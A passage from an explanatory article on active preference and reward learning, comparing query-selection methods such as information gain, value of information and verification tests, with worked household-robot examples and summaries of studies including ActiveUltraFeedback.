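The search can still settle on options that people can hardly tell apart. In their example, a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the user's favourite. Volume removal offers a choice between 4.9 and 5.1, which splits the range at 5. Suppose the reward falls by one point for each metre per second away from the favourite. A user whose favourite is 7 prefers 5.1 by only 0.2 points and, under the Bradley-Terry model, picks it 55% of the time. A choice between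 2 and 8 also splits the range at 5, but the same user picks 8 in 98% of cases.

### Information gain

Information gain removes the part of the uncertainty that comes from the person:

$$I = H(a) - \sum_R P(R)\,H(a \mid R)$$

The second term is the average entropy the answer would still have if the system knew the reward function. The answer has an entropy of 0.469 bits if the owner picks one route 90% of the time, and one bit if the owner tosses a coin. For the trade-off query, the average is 0.8 × 0.469 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.575 bits, so the gain is 1 − 0.575 = 0.425 bits.

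| Query | Predictive uncertainty (bits) | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | 1 | 0.5 | 0.425 |
| Obvious | 0.469 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Lookalike | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Calculating from the change in the robot's beliefs gives the same number. If the owner answers "quiet", the probabilities become 0.72 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.20 for C, and their entropy falls from 1.52 bits to 1.10. The answer "noisy" has the same effect with A and B swapped.

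The title of Bıyık and colleagues' paper comes from this subtraction. A query scores well when the system cannot predict the answer but the person, whatever they want, can give it confidently. The formula needs no separate term for how easy a question is to answer, and it takes about as much computation as volume removal.

They compared the two methods on four simulated tasks, including driving a car and tossing objects into baskets, with 100 simulated users. Information gain learned faster on all four, and users gave fewer wrong answers to its questions, especially the early ones. Adding an "about equal" option helped volume removal, because a question comparing two identical routes no longer got the maximum score, but volume removal still learned more slowly than information gain.

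They then recruited 15 people for two of the simulated tasks and 12 for a Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. On a seven-point scale, people rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). In both simulations, volume removal produced significantly more pairs that people could not tell apart. Participants in the simulations also saw the behaviour each method had learned from their answers, and significantly preferred the information-gain result (p < 0.05).

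These samples are small, and the researchers had asked all participants to rank the relevant features beforehand to encourage consistent answers. People who haven't ranked the features may find all the questions harder. As Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge, the method also relies entirely on the answer model to estimate how easy a question is.

Information gain needs a collection of plausible reward functions to average over, which is hard to get from a neural network. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* uses 200 numbers to stand in for all the network's weights and keeps a posterior over those numbers. It updates the posterior after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking an unknown quantity through noisy measurements, and then draws 100 reward models from it. The study compared acquisition functions on 12 simulated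 control tasks with 60 queries each. Information gain was the only one that matched or beat random querying for all five ways of representing uncertainty.

One alternative that performed worse than information gain was disagreement, the variance in the choices that the sampled reward models predict. This measure counts a 51% prediction as a full vote, so two nearly identical routes can split the vote evenly and look like an important dispute. The comparison favoured information gain in one respect, because the Bradley-Terry model generated the answers, so the assumed answer model was correct. The reward networks were also small, and the paper leaves open whether the method works for very large ones.

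These formulas can only rank the available questions. If the flat's layout never forces a choice between quiet and the rug, no query built from its routes will distinguish A from B. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) therefore also designs the environments in which its examples take place. With 10 simulated users, this produced more informative questions in the first 10 rounds and found the true reward within 15. However, nobody may ever meet the invented cases in real life. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) asks clinicians to compare only outcomes observed in real patients, so that the comparisons stay realistic.

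### Differences that change behaviour

Information gain counts every bit equally, including bits the system will never use. The flat has neither stairs nor a lift, but suppose each of the robot's three hypotheses comes in two equally likely versions, one in which the owner wants it to use stairs and one in which the owner prefers a lift. The owner would pick the favoured option 90% of the time, so a question about stairs and lifts gains 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. That is more than the 0.425 bits from the trade-off query, even though the robot has no use for the answer.

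Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let designers state which differences count. They supply a function $f(R, R')$ that is high when two reward functions are equivalent for the purpose at hand. The system then picks the query after which two reward functions, drawn independently from its updated beliefs, should be most alike:

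$$\sum_a P(a) \sum_{R,R'} P(R \mid a)\,P(R' \mid a)\,f(R, R')$$

In the robot example, let $f$ be 1 when both draws agree on which of A, B and C is right, and 0 otherwise. Before any question, the draws agree with probability 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.36. The trade-off query raises this to 0.72² + 0.08² + 0.20² = 0.565, whichever answer the owner gives. A question about stairs and lifts leaves it at 0.36. Information gain is the special case of this formula in which $f$ is the logarithm of the posterior probability of the reward function.

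The choice of $f$ matters most when a system learns in one setting and works in another. Ellis and colleagues simulated a robot arm that feeds a patient. The system asked its questions using one model of arm, and they tested the learned reward on a different model. In another test, the system asked for comparisons between comments from a Reddit forum for veterinary advice, and they tested the standard of good writing it learned on a philosophy forum. Their method beat information gain in both tests and in a synthetic one, by up to 85%. All the answers were simulated. In the Reddit test, one choice of $f$ also did worse than another on the measure it was designed to improve, possibly because the method plans only one question ahead.

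An earlier method by Wilde and colleagues (2020) looks for two plausible reward functions whose best plans would do worst when each is scored by the other function, and asks the person to choose between those plans. For the household robot, this produces the trade-off query. But the system must be able to work out the best plan for any reward function, which often takes a lot of computation. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) offers a simpler compromise that balances two kinds of comparison with an adjustable weight. Some are between strong candidates, and others are between candidates whose predicted chance of winning is most uncertain.

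Bajgar and colleagues tested how much the choice of target matters. They compared a method that chooses queries to learn about the reward of every square with one that chooses queries to learn about *regret*, the amount that the system's current plan loses compared with the best plan. In a grid of 100 squares with only two possible starting points, most squares hardly matter. There, a version of the regret method that gave more weight to squares the system expected to visit reached zero regret by the 50th query, well ahead of the reward method. Without the weighting, the regret method did about as well as the reward method. The two methods also performed similarly on a grid of 64 squares where the system could start anywhere.

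### The value of an answer

Each question takes the person's time, so the robot should eventually stop asking and act. Suppose it has to take one of the two mixed routes now. Under A or B, the right route has a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, while under C either route has a reward of 0.5. Without asking, the expected reward is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50 for either route. After the answer "quiet", the expected reward of the quiet route is 0.72 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.82, and after "noisy" the noisy route does equally well. The trade-off query therefore raises the expected reward by 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32, and the robot should ask it if the penalty for taking the person's time is smaller than that.

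In general, if $U(x)$ is the payoff of action $x$, the *value of information* of a question is

$$\sum_a P(a)\,\max_x \mathbb{E}[U(x) \mid a] \;-\; \max_x \mathbb{E}[U(x)]$$

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) subtracts a penalty for asking from this and notes that the result cannot be positive when the answer would not change the system's beliefs, its authorisation, or the value of its later actions. Authorisation is included because permission can matter even when beliefs are settled. For example, a robot may be certain that its owner wants an old chair thrown out and still have good reason to ask first.

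If the robot knew the right hypothesis, its expected payoff would be 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. This limits the value of any question to 0.40 at the start and to 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08 after one answer. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) uses this limit as a stopping test. Stopping is certainly right when even perfect information would be worth less than the next observation costs. The paper stresses that cost and benefit need a common unit. In its example, an analyst's time costs £5 per document, and each relevant document found saves £200 in litigation.

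Below the ceiling, valuing one question at a time can mislead. Suppose the owner has answered "quiet", the robot is considering repeating the trade-off query, and the owner's mistakes are independent. Another "quiet" would confirm the plan. A "noisy" would make A and B equally likely, at 0.295 each, so the quiet route would be as good as the other. Neither answer would give the robot a reason to change its route, so a second question on its own is worth nothing, even though it gains 0.23 bits of information.

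Two more questions are useful together because two "noisy" answers would outweigh the first "quiet". Planning for both raises the expected payoff from 0.82 to 0.878. If each question subtracts 0.02 from the payoff, the robot should keep asking, but a rule that looks only one question ahead would make it stop. *Preference Construction* (2025) looks further ahead by searching through possible sequences of questions and answers, and chooses questions by how much they reduce uncertainty over the whole interview.

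Bıyık and colleagues instead measure the cost of a question in bits. Their robot stops when the best available question would yield less information than it costs. They prove that asking a series of questions would not be worthwhile at that point either, because several answers together never carry more information than the sum of what each carries alone. The proof covers only series fixed in advance, and a robot that chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers can sometimes do better than stopping.

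If each question costs 0.23 bits, Bıyık and colleagues' rule tells the robot to stop after its first "quiet", because the next question has an expected gain of only 0.226 bits. But if the robot asks a second question, and a third only when the second answer is "noisy", the expected gain exceeds the expected cost by about 0.017 bits. This happens because a surprising answer makes the next question more informative, which the proof does not account for. The loss is tiny, and in the researchers' simulations the rule stopped close to the best moment. They had tuned the cost on one set of simulated users and tested it on another. Outside a simulation, it is harder to decide how many bits a minute of the owner's time is worth.

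Designers can avoid that conversion by setting a performance standard and stopping when the system meets it. Bajgar and colleagues stop when the probability that the system's plan loses more than a tolerance $\epsilon$ is at most $\delta$. They prove that until the system meets this standard, some demonstration yields at least a minimum amount of information. Since the initial uncertainty is finite, the process has to end.

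The proof gives only a loose bound on the number of demonstrations needed. For a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves, the formula allows up to about 1.5 trillion demonstrations, given limits of 0.1 each, their setting for a reliable expert, and an assumed discount factor of 0.9 per step on future rewards. Their weighted method met the same standard on its 100-square grid within 50 demonstrations.

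### Asking in the middle of a task

A robot performing a task has to decide at every step whether to interrupt someone with a question. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) train a robot in advance on many versions of a task, each with its own reward function, so it can estimate how good each action is under each function. During the task, the robot keeps a probability for each version. At each step, it considers pairs of possible actions and computes how much it expects its choice of action to improve if it learns which of the two the person prefers. It asks about the pair with the largest expected improvement if that improvement exceeds a threshold.

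In their example, a car is stuck behind a slower one and has no room to move left. An aggressive driver would want it to overtake on the right, while a cautious one would want it to slow down. Because the two reward functions lead to such different actions, the car asks for human input.

The calculation simplifies the problem by assuming that the robot will ask nothing more during the task, which undervalues waiting for a better moment to ask. It also estimates the value of each action as though the robot will later know which version of the task it faces, and this overestimates how well the robot will do. Myers and colleagues argue, without proof, that the errors partly cancel because the robot would ask again at later moments when the versions call for different actions.

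They tested the method in a driving simulation with 22 people, who first stated their preferred lane and speed. Under the *uncertainty* baseline, the car asked whenever it was sufficiently unsure how good its best action was, and under the *random* baseline, it asked at random moments. Participants did not know which method the car was using.

| Measure | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random |
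|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Questions repeated at consecutive steps | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Gap from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| "Asked at the important decision points" (out of 7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| "Drove in the way I wanted" (out of 7) | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

Most of the uncertainty baseline's questions were repeats. Under this baseline, the car asks whenever its uncertainty is above a threshold, whether or not another answer would help, so it repeats a question when the answer doesn't bring the uncertainty below the threshold. The method based on the value of information had the best average on all five of the participants' ratings. It was significantly better than the random baseline on every rating, but significantly better than the uncertainty baseline only on asking at important points.

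Myers and colleagues chose the threshold to produce roughly the number of questions they wanted, without basing it on a measurement of how much an interruption bothers a driver. The study therefore shows that the questions were well placed, but not whether eight was the right number. The method also assumes that the person answers at once, which the researchers accept may be unrealistic in city traffic. They suggest predicting useful questions several steps ahead to give people more time.

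### Testing what the robot has learned

After the questions stop, someone still has to judge whether the learned reward is good enough. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) have the person question the robot instead, which they compare to a driving test. They call the robot *ε-value aligned* if, from every starting point, its plan is worth at most $\epsilon$ less to the person than the best plan.

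A test can be much shorter than the learning that came before it, because the tester doesn't need to find the exact reward. Suppose the owner cares about both quiet and the rug, the flat always offers a route that is good on both counts, and the robot's reward is a weighted sum of those two features. The owner needs to ask only whether the robot prefers quiet to noise when both routes avoid the rug, and whether it prefers going around the rug to crossing it when both routes are quiet. A robot that answers yes to both gives each feature a positive weight, so it will always take a route that is good on both counts. The owner doesn't learn how the robot would trade quiet against the rug, but the robot never has to make that trade in this flat.

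Brown and colleagues generalise this to any number of features. Each answer divides the possible weights along a flat boundary, and the test keeps just enough questions to ensure that only weights leading to the right behaviour can pass. The preferences have to be strict, because a robot that gives every feature a weight of zero might happen to behave perfectly but would rate any other behaviour just as highly.

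In one grid world, a robot on an island has to reach a goal worth 50 points. It loses one point for each ordinary square it crosses and 50 for each water square. Two questions are enough to verify any robot that maximises a reward built from those features. One checks that it prefers reaching the goal to wandering over more ordinary squares, and the other that it prefers crossing ordinary squares to crossing water.

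They also prove that two specially constructed test environments are enough to verify a robot across every environment with the same states and reward, provided the tester can see the robot's whole plan in both tests. By comparison, the number of queries needed to learn a reward function grows with the logarithm of the number of states.

Most people cannot write down their reward function, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from people's choices. An active querying method collects preferences between pairs of driving clips, and a program then removes redundant questions. With synthetic answers, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them used only six of the 100 original questions. In a pilot study with people's answers, the resulting test was 72% accurate.

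The guarantees assume that the robot's answers and its behaviour come from the same reward function, and that this function uses the same features as the person's. Otherwise, a robot could pass a test about quiet and the rug and still drive past the sleeping baby's cot.

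## Putting the question so that a person can answer it

Information gain favours questions the person should find easy, but Bıyık and colleagues estimate how easy a question is only from the gap in reward between the options. An owner may also struggle because the clip was confusing, the rug was out of view, or neither route is acceptable. Designers can change the form of the question, the cases it covers, or what they tell the person before asking.

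### What each kind of answer reveals

So far the household robot has asked only for comparisons. Other forms trade effort for information in different ways:

| Form | Example | What the answer gives | Effort | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Was this route good?" | A verdict on one case | Low | Leaves open which feature was at fault |
| Comparison | "Which route is better?" | The order of two cases | Low, but the person has to watch both | Both routes may be bad |
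| Rating | "Score this route from 1 to 10" | A rough size for the preference | The person has to keep a steady scale | The scale drifts between cases |
| Correction | The owner steers the robot off the rug | A better action at that moment | Someone has to watch the robot | The robot may treat every other action as wrong |
| Demonstration | The owner drives the route | A complete example | High | The owner neglects one feature while managing another |
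| Open question | "What matters when I cross the flat?" | Features and reasons | The owner has to find the words | The description is incomplete |

One clear advantage of open questions is that they can bring in a feature the designers left out. An owner who can only choose between two routes for a robot cannot mention the sleeping baby. The owner might demonstrate a route that stays well away from the cot, but a robot with no hypothesis about cots could not tell why.

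*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a system that switches between forms of feedback as it learns to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. The system groups similar situations and asks more questions about the groups where recent feedback contradicted its predictions. It then chooses a form by weighing how much it has learned from that form, how likely the person is to answer in it, and how much effort the answer takes. It also gives a bonus to forms it has rarely tried.

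On four simulated tasks, this system did about as well as the alternatives or better, but avoiding damage raised its cost of reaching the goal. In a task about crossing a city without trampling the grass, that cost averaged 49, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored side effects and 51 for one that knew about them from the start.

When the robot used only one form of feedback, corrections reduced side effects with fewer answers than the other forms, but somebody had to supervise the robot constantly. Simple approval needed many more answers, and choosing the safer of two actions worked less well. Both worked better when combined with corrections. The best order varied by task. Demonstrations helped more before corrections when the robot was pushing a box, and after corrections when it was avoiding vases.

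Some of these differences come from how the robot interpreted the answers. After a comparison, it marked the losing action as unacceptable, even if both actions were safe and the person had picked at random. A robot using the Bradley-Terry model would draw a milder conclusion, so the poor result for comparisons may not apply to the methods in the previous sections. Anand and Saisubramanian also simulated most of the feedback, took the rest from recordings of people playing a video game, and assumed that every answer was immediate and accurate. They told the robot in advance how much effort each form of feedback took and how likely the person was to give it, which somebody would have to measure in practice.

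### Ties and missing opinions

When a person with no opinion is forced to choose, the robot can treat the answer as evidence of a preference. If an owner with no view on the trade-off between quiet and the rug has to pick a route and tosses a coin, the robot raises its probability for either A or B from 0.40 to 0.72, depending on how the coin lands.

Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, simulate people who can also answer "I don't know". The probability of picking $x$ over $y$ becomes

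$$P(x) = \frac{e^{R(x)}}{e^{R(x)} + e^{1 + R(y)}}$$

and the probability of "I don't know" is $(e^2 - 1)\,P(x)\,P(y)$. This is 46% when the two rewards are equal. With the household robot's rewards scaled as in the previous section, it falls to 19% when one route is better. An "I don't know" in answer to the trade-off query therefore raises C, the hypothesis that the owner cares about both equally, from 0.20 to 0.37.

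That conclusion is right if the owner is torn between two things that matter. But if the owner has never thought about the rug, or could not see it in the clip, the robot should leave its probabilities unchanged. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "impossible to compare", like those in Christiano and colleagues' experiment, avoid the confusion. The robot could also respond to "don't know" by changing the form of the question, for instance by showing a longer clip or asking what the owner would want to find out first.

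### Cases that have not happened yet

A robot that asks only about its own past behaviour may never encounter the informative cases, or may cause damage when it does. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents a method called ReQueST, in which the system invents behaviour and asks a person about it before acting.

Their example is the trolley problem, in which a driver can divert a runaway train from several people towards one. Someone who counts lives and someone who refuses to cause a death would both divert the train if the other track were empty, and neither would if more people stood on it. Their answers differ only when diverting the train would kill someone but save more people. That case is rare in ordinary driving, so the system has to construct it.

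ReQueST starts by recording random behaviour, from which it learns a model of how the world responds to actions. It then searches for sequences of events $\tau$ that maximise

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ measures how useful a label would be, $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the sequence under the learned model, and $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The system rotates between four versions of $J$:

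- **Uncertainty**, where an ensemble of reward models disagrees.
- **High predicted reward**, which shows the person what the system would aim for and can expose behaviour that scores well by mistake.
- **Low predicted reward**, which adds examples of danger that ordinary behaviour seldom produces.
- **Novelty**, which covers cases unlike those already labelled and helps early on, when the ensemble's estimates of uncertainty are poor.

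In a simple navigation task, training began in one corner of a square and testing in the opposite corner, near a trap. Systems that requested labels only for behaviour they had tried in training never learned about the trap and failed 75% of the time in testing. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position and never entered the trap. It could request labels for dangerous behaviour without carrying it out, though the random behaviour at the start can itself be dangerous. Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe demonstrations or records of past failures for that stage instead.

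The best level of realism for the invented cases depended on the task. For navigation, the realism term had to be off, because an agent starting in the training corner was so unlikely to reach the trap. For recognising handwritten digits, where training used 5 to 9 and testing used 0 to 4, an intermediate setting worked best. In a car racing game that started the same way in training and testing, allowing only sequences that were possible under the learned model worked best.

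All the users were simulated and labelled cases using the true reward function. Reddy and colleagues point out that real people may find unrealistic cases hard to interpret, in which case the cases should be more realistic than these results suggest. An owner can judge a robot crossing the rug with muddy wheels, but if a clip shows the robot sliding halfway through a wall, the owner's label may have nothing to do with their preferences.

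Uncertainty about the facts can also make a case more revealing. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies choices between two actions where one is right but the person may not know which. Suppose the robot's wheels are muddy with probability $q$. A detour around the rug incurs a loss of $c$ if the wheels are clean, and crossing the rug incurs a loss of $1-c$ if they are muddy. The expected loss is $(1-q)c$ for the detour and $q(1-c)$ for crossing, so the detour is at least as good exactly when $q \geq c$.

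If the owner knows whether the wheels are muddy, $q$ is 0 or 1, and every owner makes the same choice whatever their value of $c$. An owner who sends the robot around at a 30% chance of mud has a $c$ of at most 0.3, and so considers a muddy rug at least 2.3 times as bad as a wasted detour. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions an observer needs is inversely proportional to the tolerated error and to how often cases fall near the person's threshold. They also show that the observer can sometimes recover $c$ exactly from people who decide badly, for example by ignoring some of the evidence.

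Laidlaw and Russell's theorems concern decisions that people make anyway. A system that can ask could choose the probabilities itself and halve the possible range of $c$ each time, so seven answers without mistakes would narrow the range to less than 0.01. But they say people may judge a described risk differently from one they experience, which is a reason to prefer observation. An owner who reads "30% chance of mud" may not answer as they would with the robot standing at the edge of the rug.

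### Questions written by a language model

Open questions used to be hard to automate, because a program had to write them and interpret the replies. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to do both. The model interviewed people for up to five minutes in one of three ways: inventing borderline examples for them to label, asking yes-or-no questions, or asking open questions. It then predicted how each person would judge new cases, giving a probability for each answer.

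Each of the 388 participants worked on one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some wrote a paragraph describing their preferences instead of being interviewed. Others, working on the article subject, labelled examples that the researchers chose at random or for variety.

GPT-4's interviews improved its final predictions more than the written paragraphs did in six of 10 comparisons, and in seven of 10 on a measure that also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs on every subject, although the difference was not statistically significant for stealing bread. For articles, open questions did significantly better than either way of labelling existing examples. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and found the examples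 and yes-or-no questions easiest.

Descriptions can fail because people may not think of an exception until they see a concrete case. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu".

Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had changed people's preferences. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after an interview with the share who said yes after writing a paragraph, and found no shift. This is evidence against a large effect in one direction. But each group had only 20 to 30 people, and nobody gave answers both before and after an interview, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

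GPT-4 chose its questions without calculating what information it still lacked. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) tests a system called OPEN, which keeps an explicit estimate of its uncertainty. OPEN chose better comparisons than a language model working alone, and it also made better predictions when both worked from the same questions. When a language model made the predictions, open-ended questions were far more useful than comparisons, but OPEN's own prediction method could not use the answers to them.

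Later researchers have trained models to ask questions. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, start from a full profile of a user, generate questions and answers that would reveal it, and then remove the answers one at a time. They train the model to reverse this process by asking questions that recover the missing parts, and report that it became significantly better at drawing out preferences. *From Weights to Words* (2026) has a language model list general reasons why different people might choose each of two options. For two routes through a flat, such a list might include keeping away from a cot, which would give the robot the missing feature before it asks anything.

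Much of this work depends on simulated people. *TO-GATE* (2025) trains one model to ask questions and another to summarise the replies. Language models also play the users, and the paper acknowledges that real people may differ. Li and colleagues had earlier tested GPT-4 as a substitute for people by having it play invented characters. It imitated people well on articles and email addresses, but not on moral questions. If newer models have the same weakness, simulated interviews will be least reliable for questions about values.

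### Questions that show what the robot has learned

People also learn from the questions they receive. Habibian and colleagues describe a robot that has learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question might compare a low path that ends at the stack with a high path that misses it. The answer would show how high to carry the dishes, but someone watching would probably think the robot had not learned where to stack them.

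Their model assumes that people expect a question to match what the robot has learned. If both options stack the dishes correctly but differ in height, the person concludes that the robot understands stacking but is unsure about height. The robot scores each possible question by its information gain plus a weight times the probability that the person would correctly infer what the robot has learned. As the robot gets answers, it has less left to learn, and its questions increasingly serve to show what it knows.

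In an online survey, 50 people watched questions that the researchers had designed purely to show what a robot had learned, and correctly identified which features it was unsure about. Simulations then compared these questions with ones chosen purely for information gain, and with a method that combined the two goals. Each single-goal method did no better than random questions at the other goal. The combined method did nearly as well at each goal as the better of the single-goal methods.

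Ten people then taught a real robot arm three tasks, answering eight questions for each. They rated the combined method's questions as easier and clearer about what the robot had learned, but their ratings of the behaviour it learned did not differ significantly between methods. With another ten people, Habibian and colleagues secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. People who answered the purely informative questions were unsure whether it had learned any of the three preferences. With the combined method, they recognised that it had learned the other two preferences but not which cup to pick up. Recognising what the robot hasn't learned matters when its owner has to decide whether to let it work alone.

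### Telling the person what to look at

A robot can tell people what it is unsure about so that they don't have to infer it. First it has to work out which features people neglected in its earlier lessons. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person teaching a robot to carry coffee. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the cup passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot cannot tell whether the distance doesn't matter or the person was too busy to control it.

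Their model makes the ambiguity exact. Let $\phi_i(\tau)$ be the amount of feature $i$ in a demonstration $\tau$, $\theta_i$ the weight that the person gives this feature, and $\beta_i$ the attention they paid to it. Then

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Bigr)$$

The demonstrations depend only on the product $\beta_i\theta_i$, which is zero both for a person who does not care about the laptop and for one who cares a great deal but paid it no attention.

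The robot looks for neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations, since one that people control should stay fairly constant. Because some features naturally vary more than others, Merker and colleagues simulate behaviour that pursues each feature and behaviour that ignores it, and record the typical spread in both cases. Bayes' rule then gives the most probable set of neglected features. Features that are irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple, would also vary widely, so a language model helps screen them out. The robot then names the neglected features and asks for new demonstrations.

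In October 2026, the same three researchers argued in *Asking Smarter Questions* that this returns the task to someone who has already struggled with it. Their new method has the person make comparisons instead, and it uses the list of neglected features twice.

It first changes the robot's prior, which is a bell curve over possible feature weights. For well-taught features, the robot keeps what it learned from the demonstrations. For neglected features, it discards the old estimate and treats every weight as equally plausible. For irrelevant features, it concentrates the curve around zero. The more consistently the language model judged a feature irrelevant over 10 attempts, the tighter the curve. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so the comparisons with the highest information gain are those that differ in them. Without this step, the robot would spend its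 early questions correcting false conclusions from the demonstrations.

The robot also uses the list to explain its questions. Before the comparisons, it names the feature it is unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks the person to focus on that feature. The robot then uses an answer model in which the person ignores everything else.

The researchers simulated a robot arm carrying either a utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop, with one or two neglected features. The new prior's largest advantage over the standard method was 30.8%, after four questions in one version of the stove task. Averaged over all 20 versions, the advantage was 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after 10. The prior can also do harm if the robot wrongly lists a well-taught feature as neglected, because the robot then throws away good information and has to learn it again.

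In the user study, 12 people each tried the old and new priors, both with and without an explanation. They answered 10 questions on each of two coffee tasks. Earlier teaching had neglected the laptop in one task and a nearby person in the other. The new prior and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001), and each helped about as much as the other when used alone. Using both improved the reward more than their separate effects would predict (p = 0.002).

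Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand. Average workload on a 100-point scale was about 17 with an explanation and 25 without. But when participants ranked all four versions, they did not significantly prefer the ones with explanations. Answering comparisons took much less physical effort than giving demonstrations did for another group of 12 people (3.8 against 31.7 points), but total workload did not differ significantly.

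These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, and a simulated teacher provided the flawed demonstrations. They also told participants to aim for an upright cup that stayed close to the table and away from the laptop and the person. The study therefore measured how well people could convey goals they had been given.

An explanation that makes a question easier to answer also influences what the person considers when answering. In the simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but performance then declined because the answers didn't show how to trade that feature off against the others. Some participants noticed the same problem. One did not know how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance all the features. The researchers suggest widening the person's focus as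 the robot learns, but have not tested when to do so.

The answer model has a related weakness. If someone ignores the instruction and chooses the path that keeps the cup upright, the robot will attribute the choice to the distance from the laptop. The robot's question may also suggest to someone who has never cared about that distance that they should. Merker and colleagues direct attention to a feature to find out whether the person neglected it or doesn't care about it, and such a suggestion could lead the robot to mistake indifference for neglect. The user study could not detect this effect because every participant already knew that the laptop mattered. A test would need people with their own preferences, including some who don't mind how close the coffee comes to the laptop.

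## How many labels active querying saves

Finding a good question takes computing time, and explaining it takes some of the person's attention. Active querying is worthwhile only if the system then needs fewer answers than it would with random questions. Suppose the household robot picks at random from its trade-off, obvious and lookalike queries. Two in three questions give it no new information, so it needs about three times as many as a robot that always asks about the trade-off. If every query in its pool were about the trade-off between quiet and the rug, picking at random would work just as well. The saving depends on how much the available questions differ in value and how well the acquisition function ranks them.

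### Early tests on games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models at once, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. They compared this with training on random pairs. A program used the true reward to supply the labels, 700 for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game. Choosing pairs by disagreement did not reliably help, and in some tasks it "actually impairs performance". They regarded disagreement as a crude approximation of the value of information, and left choosing pairs by that value to later work.

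The timing of the questions had a clearer effect. When all the questions came at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. Questions spread throughout training covered new behaviour as it appeared, even when the program drew the pairs at random, so random choice from current behaviour is a fairly strong baseline.

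Using a reward model cut the human feedback needed by roughly a factor of 1,000, which left little for active querying to save. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of 5,000 human labels at about $36, at the US minimum wage, and the computing for one Atari run at about $25. Halving the labels would have saved about $18, less than the $25 added by a selection method that doubled the computing. The saving would be larger if each label needed a doctor or a lawyer.

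Paid contractors also supplied labels. On the robotics tasks, it typically took one to two human labels to match one of the program's. On most of the Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse. But the contractors answered only selected questions, so the test against random questions doesn't show whether selection helps when people do the labeling.

### A large saving and no saving on language models

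Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that actively selecting which answers to compare can match or beat other ways of collecting comparisons with as little as one-sixth of the labels. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 language models from 12 families wrote an answer, giving 435 possible pairs. A selection rule picked one pair, and another language model, rather than a person, judged it. The judge scored both answers from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average counted as preferred.

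The researchers used the comparisons to train a reward model, which they tested on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They also used the comparisons to train Tulu 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). DPO adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model, so that preferred answers become more probable and rejected ones less. The researchers tested the trained model on four benchmarks covering mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general quality. The table gives gains in percentage points over the starting model.

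| Rule for choosing the pair | Answers judged per prompt | Gain of the DPO model | Gain of the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that are probably among the best | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One probably good answer, one probably bad | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest gap that is still plausible | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst after judging all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
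| Large Qwen 3 model always preferred to a small one | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

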